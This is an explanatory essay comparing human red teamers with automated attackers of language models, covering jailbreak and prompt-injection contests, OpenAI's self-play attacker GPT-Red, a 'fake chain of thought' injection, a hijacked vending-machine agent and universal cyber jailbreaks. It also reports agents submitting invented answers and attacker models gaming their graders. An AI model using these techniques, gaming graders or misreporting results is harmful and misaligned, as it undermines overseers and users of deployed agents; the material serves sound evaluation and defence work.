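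Dawson and colleagues also say that agents were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. They compared the minutes an agent spent on a successful run with the average hours between a person's first attempt and their solution. People took an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days, to solve Turtle, but probably nobody worked on it continuously for that long. Agents may well be much faster, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

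The agents also submitted 73,182 wrong answers, some obviously invented. This did little harm on Crucible because the platform could reject wrong strings immediately. In ordinary red teaming, where most findings have no secret string to prove them, a person might have to triage every false report.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and agents can probably solve more of the challenges now. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) reported that newer models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were rapidly outpacing tests built on staged hacking challenges. David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that such tests still measure only the "bare bones fundamentals" and don't show whether a system can do something dangerous in a real environment.

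### Where Dreadnode keeps people in 2026

By May 2026 Dreadnode had an agent that runs most of a red-teaming exercise itself. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes how it works. A person states a goal in ordinary language, such as finding out whether a model will write malware. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, writes the code, runs the attacks, scores the replies and prepares a report. The person can then ask the agent to try a different method or keep working on an attack that partly succeeded.

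People therefore mainly decide what to test and check what the agent found. They can change a finding from a jailbreak to a refusal, adjust its severity and record their reasons, and the software recalculates the totals. Dheekonda and colleagues explain that automated graders can overstate severity or mistake partial help for a full jailbreak. This workflow differs from the order Dreadnode recommended in 2025 because people no longer have to come up with the attack.

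Their test on Llama Scout, a Meta model, suggests that the checking is needed, because the agent's reported success rate would mislead a developer who saw nothing else. The agent ran 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours and reported a success rate of 85%, based on 573 findings. But only 401 attacks were full jailbreaks and 20 were partial, or 62% together. The other 253 were refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must have come from refusals. Exactly 152 findings were rated low severity.

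The agent's severity ratings depend on the type of goal and how fully the model complied. Complete ransomware was rated critical, while a job advertisement with gendered wording was rated high, one level below. Unlike Scale's scheme for cyber misuse, the ratings don't measure how much the reply would help someone cause harm. One language model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so any blind spot it had could have affected both.

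Dheekonda and colleagues say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, but they didn't have experts test Llama Scout for comparison, and they acknowledge they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The three hours show how quickly software can run a large set of attacks, but not whether experts would have found something worse.

### Did automated search find more severe flaws?

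A study from December 2025 does compare people with software on severity. The software started from known attacks, changed them over many rounds, and kept those that worked or added something new. The researchers ran it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and reported 47 distinct flaws, 21 of them of high severity. Three AI safety experts, working manually with a set procedure and the same number of queries, found 12 flaws. Even if all 12 were of high severity, the software found more high-severity flaws than the experts did.

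Three experts are a small baseline, and another three might have done much better or worse. The software also relied on human work, since its seeds came from vulnerability databases and published research. When the researchers removed these seeds, the search found 28 flaws instead of 47. That is still more than the experts found, but the drop suggests that much of the software's advantage came from building on attacks others had already discovered. The comparison is probably better evidence for giving software good seeds than for leaving people out.

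Human experts graded the flaws, which is better than relying on a model to judge its own attacks. But the "high-severity" label covers more than potential harm. The experts scored each flaw from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Severity made up only 40% of the weighted total, and a total of 7 or more counted as high severity. A flaw that scored 3 for severity and 10 for everything else would total 7.2 and qualify, while one that scored 10 for severity and 4 for everything else would total 6.4 and not qualify.

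One published example shows how generous the label could be. The researchers asked the model for samples of its training data, and it replied with a credit card number and a medical record. They classed this as a high-severity data leak, while noting that the model had made the details up. Someone could mistake them for real data, but no real person's information had leaked. A proper comparison of the two sides would need the severity scores alone for all 47 automated findings and all 12 manual ones, preferably from graders who didn't know which findings were automated.

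## Public contests: hundreds of people against automated search

Three experts can't represent everyone who might attack a model. Public contests draw hundreds of people, and researchers have run automated search on some of the same scenarios. People usually do better, but the two have rarely been tested under the same conditions.

### Several turns against one message

In a 2024 study at Scale, people succeeded much more often than automated attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues, compared experienced red teamers with six automated attack methods on 240 harmful requests. The targets were versions of a small Llama 3 model, each with a different defence. The table shows the share of requests on which each side succeeded.

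| Defence | People | Best automated method | Any of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% (developers' tests) | not run |

People had a success rate above 70% against LAT and Cygnet, while the best automated method stayed in single digits. But people could hold a conversation, while each automated method had to succeed with one message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. A model that refuses a harmful message may still comply in a conversation where each message looks harmless, so the number of turns explains part of the gap. Li and colleagues suggest limiting people to one turn or giving software several. Either change would help separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of using people. They left out an existing automated multi-turn attack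 because its code wasn't available.

Other conditions differed too. Up to three people tried each request, for up to 30 minutes apiece, without seeing one another's work. A second person tried if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. Two of the automated methods could use the model's internal values, which people couldn't see, but all six ran at default settings and cost far less than people. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as a claim that people are better.

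The ranking of the defences may matter more than the size of the gap. Cygnet looked safer than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often, so a developer who chose between them on automated results alone might have picked the one that was weaker against people. The comparison is rough because the automated figures for Cygnet come from a different test.

Li and colleagues also had people try to recover biosecurity knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to remove it. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within the 30-minute limit, so the researchers lifted it. In 240 hours, the red teamers got answers to 22 of 43 questions, compared with 11 for the six automated methods together. That is almost 11 hours per success, but the average successful attempt took only about 20 minutes, so most of the time evidently went on failed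 attempts.

### The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but such defences are typically tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, much of it using software alone.

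They also ran a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge took place in a simulated workplace, where an AI agent handled messages, calendars or travel plans. Contestants wrote prompt injections for the agent to come across, then watched its reasoning and actions. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task, and human judges handled appeals. Each success earned 5,000 points minus the length of the text, and the shortest successful text on each challenge won $200. This gave people a reason to keep shortening an attack after it worked.

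The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries per scenario.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them reached 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So depending on which people are counted, people were nine scenarios ahead of the search, about two ahead, or behind it.

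### Why "any of hundreds" is an uneven test

Suppose only one participant in 50 can solve a given scenario, and 200 people try it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. This collective figure is a reasonable measure for a developer who wants to know whether anybody could break a defence, but it is a poor guide to what a laboratory would get by hiring one or two people.

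The automated search ran only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would improve its results a lot, because they varied so much between runs. The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so new runs would probably help more than longer ones. If each independent run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios.

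That figure is too optimistic because some scenarios are much harder than others, and extra runs would add little where the search had almost no chance of succeeding. In a wider test against one of the defences, the same search succeeded in 99% of scenarios when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 47% when the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini.

Nasr and colleagues also report that people needed fewer queries than the automated search, but they seem to apply the query limit to each participant separately. If so, a limit of 50 queries gives 200 people 10,000 queries in total, more than 12 times as many as the search had.

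The researchers note that contestants ranged from experts to beginners, and that some may have sent large numbers of weak attempts, possibly with scripts, so an average would understate what a skilled person can do. They also note that people put more effort into some scenarios than others, whereas the automated search treated them all alike. They add that an automated attempt takes far fewer resources than a human one, so counting attempts until the first success biases the comparison against software.

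The contest's figures show how unreliable success rates per submission can be. In the challenge with a detector called PromptGuard, attacks on five of the six models had a higher success rate with the detector than without it. It is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or that people reused attacks that had already worked on the other one, than that the detector made agents easier to hijack.

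The study doesn't test a handoff, because people and software worked separately. The automated search had no human guidance about strategy, and at a glance the researchers saw nothing completely new in its attacks. An obvious next step would have been to seed it with the winning human texts in the nine scenarios where it failed. The study doesn't compare severity either, because the organisers set the attacker's goal in every scenario, so nobody could win by finding something worse for the agent to do.

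### Gray Swan's larger competitions

Gray Swan has run bigger contests of the same kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. They succeeded over 62,000 times, and all 22 models failed at least once on every type of behaviour tested. Attacks planted in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success, not counting staff and computing costs.

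The next competition, described by Dziemian and colleagues, was a prompt-injection contest with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents using tools such as email, 15 involved coding and eight involved operating a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, usually, then give its user a reply that didn't reveal it. In most scenarios a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

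Contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. The rates varied a lot between models:

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

These results aren't estimates of how often real attacks work. Contestants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, information a real attacker often wouldn't have. The organisers also asked for additional safety filters to be off, and ran most of the models without extended reasoning. On the other hand, each attack had only one turn, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt as the agent responds.

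Successes rose roughly in line with attempts on every model, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked. But many of the later successes may have reused earlier ideas. On several models the count rose faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found a good template and similar attacks followed. The 63 near-identical attacks mentioned earlier, all from one participant, were the largest of five such families, and three of the other four also came from one person each. These people tried the same template in one place after another, which software could have done instead.

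The 50 most active users, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. Losing a handful of these regulars might have changed the results more than adding another few hundred occasional visitors.

A large crowd can also fail completely. Irarrázaval (2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*) invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. At the 0.5% success rate that contestants achieved against Opus 4.5, about 30 of those emails would have succeeded.

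The newer model may explain some of the difference, but the conditions were also much harder for attackers. The assistant had instructions not to reply to emails, so most people got no feedback and sent only about three emails each. It also inferred that it was probably the target of an organised exercise. At first it read emails in batches, and obvious attacks made it suspicious of later emails, until Irarrázaval changed the setup. Contestants on Gray Swan's platform could watch what the agent did and revise their attacks.

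### Turning human attacks into an automated test

Both of Gray Swan's competitions ended with a handoff from people to software. After the 2025 contest, the organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated grader and kept up to five for each combination of model and behaviour. This gave them a benchmark of 4,700 attacks, which they ran on 19 models. A single attack per behaviour succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all behaviours. Those models included two that hadn't been in the contest, so the attacks also worked on systems other than the ones people had originally broken.

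After the next competition, Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each combination, 2,679 in total, covering 41 behaviours. Software can rerun these attacks on each new model without another contest.

The selection rule's drawback was that more of the attacks came from weak models, because contestants succeeded against them more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 for only 44. Yet the attacks from Opus 4.5 were the most useful, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. In the 2025 contest, attacks on stronger models also carried over better to weaker ones. A laboratory that wants human attacks to seed an automated search should therefore probably have people attack its most resistant model, even though they will find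 fewer successful attacks.

### How quickly the attacks go stale

When the benchmark was new, it was already of little use for testing the strongest model, Opus 4.5. Only 2.5% of its attacks worked on that model, or about 67 of the 2,679, and people had developed some of those on Opus 4.5 itself. The attacks also succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition.

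Some of the apparent decline can be due to chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If an attack works half the time, one failure against a new version is weak evidence that the developer fixed anything. Four failures in a row would be better evidence, since that would happen by chance only about 6% of the time. Rerunning the attacks several times on both the old and new versions would separate real improvement from chance.

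Developers may also train on the attacks. The organisers kept most of the benchmark private, but they gave laboratories the attacks on their own models to help make those models more robust. If a laboratory trains its next model on these attacks, a better score could mean that the model has learned to resist prompt injection in general or only that it recognises the old attacks. More training data won't necessarily solve this. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

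A low success rate for an old set of attacks can therefore be badly misleading. Nasr and colleagues found that a fixed attack template never worked against an undefended agent running on GPT-5 Mini, while their adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. By July 2026, OpenAI's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, according to *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement of a model trained to attack other models.

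Finding out whether a new model is safe takes new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues planned to refresh their competition every quarter, but the organisers held rounds more often. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model, reports that they held six between late 2025 and August 2026, including one each in June, July and August.

### What laboratories still pay people to find

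In October 2026 Gray Swan opened IPI Black, its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prizes for new prompt injections against agents. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan would release new scenarios each week until early November. Gray Swan also runs private contests for laboratories, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards.

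Skilled attackers have become harder to find. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that when the platform opened in September 2024, clever red teamers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer then was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become more resistant, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people still belong to the platform's online community, but Fredrikson said keeping them engaged had taken a lot of work. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates.

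This matters for automated testing too, because Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from the contests. If fewer people contribute new techniques, Shade will have to find more of them itself or rely on older ones. In tests against Reflection's model, Beam, Shade made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but at least one did in most of the scenarios on cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection. The same was true of fewer than half of the scenarios on biological and chemical weapons.

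Reflection also paid for 1,500 hours of red teaming through two outside companies, Handshake and Mercor. The work covered a much wider range of harms than the contests, including biological weapons, self-harm, privacy violations and coercive control. Testing continued while Reflection was developing Beam, and the company used failures from earlier rounds in training.

Reflection's own staff made more than 2,000 further attempts over 96 hours, or about one every three minutes, and used automated attackers in some categories to add variety. The safety team then read the violations that software had found and checked them against company policy. The spending shows where Reflection expected people to be useful, but not how much they added, because *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't separate the flaws they found from those that software found.

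## OpenAI: from outside experts to a model trained to attack

OpenAI also began with people, asking outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2 in early 2022 and its language model GPT-4 later that year. By July 2026 it had trained a model called GPT-Red to search for prompt injections, and reported that GPT-Red succeeded far more often than people did on a copy of one of Gray Swan's contests. People still attack OpenAI's models before release and keep finding ways past the safeguards.

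### Outside experts and what they handed over

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organised this work. Staff first list the harms that worry them, who would suffer each one and who would cause it. They use that list to decide whom to recruit. For GPT-4, the priorities were the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more. The recruits can then add risks that the staff hadn't thought of.

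OpenAI also has to choose which version of the model to give outside experts. An early version without safeguards can reveal risks that the safeguards would hide, but it is awkward to use and its flaws may be gone by release. The released product has every safeguard, but by then users may find the flaws first. Some testers get API access, which lets them send prompts in bulk, so even their campaigns may include some automation.

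Testers usually report their findings in a set format, with the prompt and response, the type of harm, and a risk rating with reasons. They are well placed to judge severity when they write the report, because they have just seen how the flaw arose and often know the subject. Staff then decide whether the behaviour breaks a policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one.

Findings from human testers can become automated tests. People testing DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like theirs and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request.

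In other cases the testers' findings raised a question for OpenAI to study. They discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which is harmless in itself. OpenAI then studied whether one model could disguise a message that another could read. Testers of GPT-4o, a later model that can speak, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered, without being asked. OpenAI built a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voices, but software could run that test only after a person had noticed the problem.

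Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this work is slow and expensive and can distress the testers. It also gets harder as models improve, because a tester needs to know more to judge whether an expert-level answer is dangerous. They hope better automation will let people concentrate on the most valuable areas and spend less time reading unpleasant material. That is a reason to run software first, although people go first in most of their examples.

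### Teaching software to vary its attacks

On the same day in November 2024, OpenAI published a method for automated red teaming. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that didn't work. Both problems come from the reward. A program rewarded only for success tends to repeat an attack that works, while one rewarded only for novelty can produce endless useless variations.

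*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method in which a language model first lists specific goals, such as particular kinds of illegal advice. OpenAI then trains a second model, the attacker, to get ChatGPT to produce each one. The attacker's reward depends on whether general moderation models classify the reply as harmful, whether the reply meets rules written for that particular goal, and how much the attack differs from earlier attempts. Without the goal-specific rules, the attacker could earn reward by drawing out an easier type of harm.

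This spreads the search over more goals and tactics, but two attacks can look different and still exploit the same weakness. The search also covers only the goals that a person or model has listed. An attacker trained this way to get illegal advice out of ChatGPT would not have revealed that a model was copying its user's voice.

MIT Technology Review reported at the time that OpenAI wanted to combine the two approaches, with software further exploring unwanted behaviour that people found, and people doing the same for what software found. The DALL-E 3 tests are an example of software building on people's findings. Ahmad and colleagues give no comparable example of experts further exploring a problem that software found.

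### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI later relied more on software to find attacks. Its internal automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in Atlas, its web browser, and OpenAI responded by retraining the model and strengthening safeguards. GPT-Red extended this approach. OpenAI built it because people can find good attacks but can't write enough varied ones to train a model on. A model trained on a small collection learns to resist those attacks but remains vulnerable to others.

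GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. For example, the defending model might have to search a company's files for customer feedback while GPT-Red tries to make it send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red is given the user's latest message and one document that it can edit. It writes an attack into the document, tries it on the defender and revises the text based on what the defender did. Sometimes it also receives the probabilities that the defender assigned to each piece of its output, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have.

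When GPT-Red stops revising its attack, it submits one final version. Automatic checks reject any edit that a real attacker couldn't have made, and an invalid attack earns no reward. The defender then continues its task with the final version in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the data leaves the company, and the defender earns one if it ignores the planted instruction and still finds the customer feedback. The defender has to find the feedback because it could otherwise earn its reward by refusing to read any documents.

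Training then adjusts both models. In smaller experiments with the same method, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current trick, then recovered when it found another. OpenAI also tested attackers that didn't learn, but self-play produced the most robust defenders. Training only the attacker also worked less well, because the attacker became good at beating one defender and worse against others.

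In early trials against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, so OpenAI trained it against a varied group of defenders. When an early version faced nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always beat the rest. The attacker had evidently learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

The rewards provide little information about severity. For prompt injection, the reward depends only on whether the attack achieves its assigned goal. For jailbreaks, a grader scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer to that request, which is a partial measure of harm. OpenAI also rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation or similar change, since the reply would give the attacker no new information.

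Some of the attackers also learned to exploit the grader. In one exercise, the defender had instructions never to output Unicode symbols, and the attacker prompted it to reply in Chinese. The grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation, though a person reading the results would probably have dismissed the reply at once. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this, and it has since improved the grading.

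OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a released GPT-5 model. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

### From GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, but used it to write prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, the model family it released in July 2026. For one set of attacks, the company measured how often each worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Earlier versions of GPT-Red wrote prompt injections to train previous models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the technical paper but GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

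The results depend a lot on how similar the test is to the training. Only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the hostile text comes from the user, succeeded against Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. For attacks hidden in material an agent reads, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the mid-sized Terra and 2.94% for the smallest model, Luna. On attacks and task types that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attempts, and 89% in the best case.

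The 3.77% is a rate per attempt. An attacker who made 50 independent attempts at that rate would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once, though the true figure is probably lower because some scenarios are much harder than others.

GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks in OpenAI's copy of the contest data. The grader recorded one success, but a person reviewed it and found that the grader was wrong. People might still succeed with new attacks written for GPT-5.6.

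### What the 84% and the 13% count

GPT-Red's best-known result comes from a copy of the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, at least one person succeeded in every shared scenario, while software succeeded in 69%. The two studies counted people's successes differently, so the newer result is not necessarily a complete reversal.

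According to the technical paper, OpenAI took scenarios containing attacks written by contestants, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write replacements. The human figure therefore seems to be the average success rate of the contestants' attacks, not the share of scenarios in which at least one person could succeed.

The contest's data support this reading. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They kept 109 against GPT-5.1, so people must have succeeded against it in at least 13 of the full 41 scenarios, or 32%. The 13% isn't likely to be a rate per attempt either, since only 3.2% of attempts in the contest succeeded. If the dataset had contained only texts that had already worked against GPT-5.1, about half or more should have worked again.

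The most likely explanation is that OpenAI replayed a mixture of human texts, many of which had originally beaten other models. Dziemian and colleagues got a similar rate, 16%, when they replayed their collection against Gemini 3 Pro. But OpenAI's copy may have used different scenarios or grading. Its announcement also describes people and GPT-Red as independently attacking GPT-5.1, which fits this explanation less well. OpenAI would have to publish the count to settle the matter.

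The technical paper's text doesn't give the number of attempts either side had. GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them before submitting one. Contestants could also revise their attacks while writing them, but the attacks were replayed without further revision and may have been written against a different model.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 suggest that the chance to revise an attack matters a lot. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without trying it out, it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could query the defender, even though OpenAI hadn't trained it as an attacker. GPT-Red did better still. So part of the gap between 13% and 84% probably comes from the chance to revise, and part from GPT-Red's training. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain if people, too, could revise their attacks against GPT-5.1.

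People had also spent less time on GPT-5.1 than on any other model in the contest, because it was added halfway through. GPT-5.1 ran without extended reasoning in the contest, while OpenAI used a high level of reasoning in its robustness tests. If OpenAI did so in this comparison too, texts that worked on the contest version might have failed because of the added reasoning.

As in Nasr and colleagues' contest, each scenario had a fixed goal, and nobody graded severity. OpenAI adds in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it never tries.

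The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is more reliable than the one with people, because both models could query the same defender. In a separate test, both models tried to steal data from a coding agent in 10 scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. Each made three runs and could apply lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This is good evidence that the training worked, and that software can now get better at attacking without a person supplying each new idea.

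### An attack that imitates the model's own thinking

An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls a "fake chain of thought" attack. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The attacker's text imitates this reasoning, and the model can mistake the planted instruction for its own conclusion. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

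OpenAI describes the class as new when its software found it, and notes that another research group found it at about the same time. Contestants were also using the idea in a contest that Dziemian and colleagues held in late 2025. They sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and the fake chain of thought had the highest success rate, 4.3% over 13,878 attempts. OpenAI's software may well have found the class independently, but software wasn't needed to find it.

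The software seems to have developed the idea a long way. During training it began with simple commands to ignore earlier instructions, and only later imitated reasoning, in increasingly elaborate forms. An idea that people used with modest success became very reliable once software could refine it, although the 95% and the 4.3% aren't comparable, because the first covers a collection of strong attacks on a single model and the second covers every attempt on 13 models.

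OpenAI also found that GPT-Red follows guidance well when someone gives it examples or suggests a general strategy. A person could therefore supply an idea and let GPT-Red develop it. OpenAI hasn't reported how many more flaws GPT-Red finds with this guidance than without it.

### The office vending machine

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system. An AI agent called Vendy, made by Andon Labs, ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talked to customers on Slack, changed prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to make Vendy order something worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

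GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. It had tested many messages in the simulation and found one that Vendy treated as coming from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced the result.

The test shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a live agent whose exact design the attacker doesn't know. But the simulation closely copied the agent, and many real attackers wouldn't have such a copy. People chose the target and the goals, and no person attempted the same three tasks for comparison. Pretending to be an administrator is an old trick that a human tester might have thought of quickly.

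### Will people fall behind as models improve?

GPT-Red's results raise the question of whether human attackers can keep up with stronger models. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied this by having language models attack one another. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 models as targets, using four published jailbreak methods modelled on human tactics.

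For each pair of attacker and target models, they measured the share of 50 harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked, and kept the result of the best method. Stronger models were better attackers and harder targets. The success rate fell steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, the capability gap is

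*δ* = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a straight line for each target:

logit(success rate) = *kδ* + *b*.

The middle estimates were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. To forecast how people would do, they assumed that a human red teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Putting that into the formula gives these success rates:

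| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted human success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the person) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

On this forecast, people become much less useful as attackers once models pass them in general ability. Laboratories would then have to rely more on software to find jailbreaks, and human red teamers who went first would often find nothing to pass on.

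But no people took part in the study, and a test score is a poor description of a red teamer. The attackers started afresh with each harmful request, while a person who finds a trick can reuse it on the next request and the next model. People can also use software, including strong models, so their ability doesn't stay fixed as the forecast assumes.

Factors other than general ability also matter for both targets and attackers. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores, probably because of how Meta had trained them. Among attackers, success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with scores on the scientific and technical parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that skill at persuasion may help, though the correlation doesn't prove it.

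They also warned that a model trained specifically to attack might not fit their curve. GPT-Red suggests they were right, since it started as GPT-5.5 and training made it a much better attacker. If training can do this for a model, experience may do something similar for a person, and the forecast for people would then be too pessimistic.

They also kept two attackers fixed and changed the model that judged the replies during the attack. Better judges were better at picking out the most promising attempt, but the share of requests on which at least one of the 25 attempts worked hardly changed. For the methods they tested, a team could therefore divide the work by letting software generate attacks with an inexpensive judge and having a person or a better grader select from them afterwards.

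### Who found what in GPT-5.6

OpenAI says it will continue human and outside testing alongside GPT-Red. One reason is that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks that take several turns. GPT-5.6's results are consistent with this. The model resists prompt injection much better than earlier models, but Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in a test of long jailbreak conversations based on internal red-teaming exercises. Outside testers also provide an independent view, which matters no matter how good GPT-Red becomes.

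OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the findings of outside testers separately from those of software. Both looked for universal jailbreaks, which work unchanged on many forbidden requests. OpenAI worries about these most because a serious cyberattack can take hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow progress.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for jailbreaks. The best one it found barely affected the model's skill. With the blocking safeguards off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak let an attacker solve 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI's repairs.

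Four private red-teaming organisations began testing on 3 June and continued for more than a month, using both experts and software. Unlike real attackers, they could see the labels that the safeguards assigned to each message and the reasoning behind those labels. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it doesn't say how many there were, how severe they were, or whether people or software found them.

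The UK AI Security Institute had similar access and also saw the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts had also found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied.

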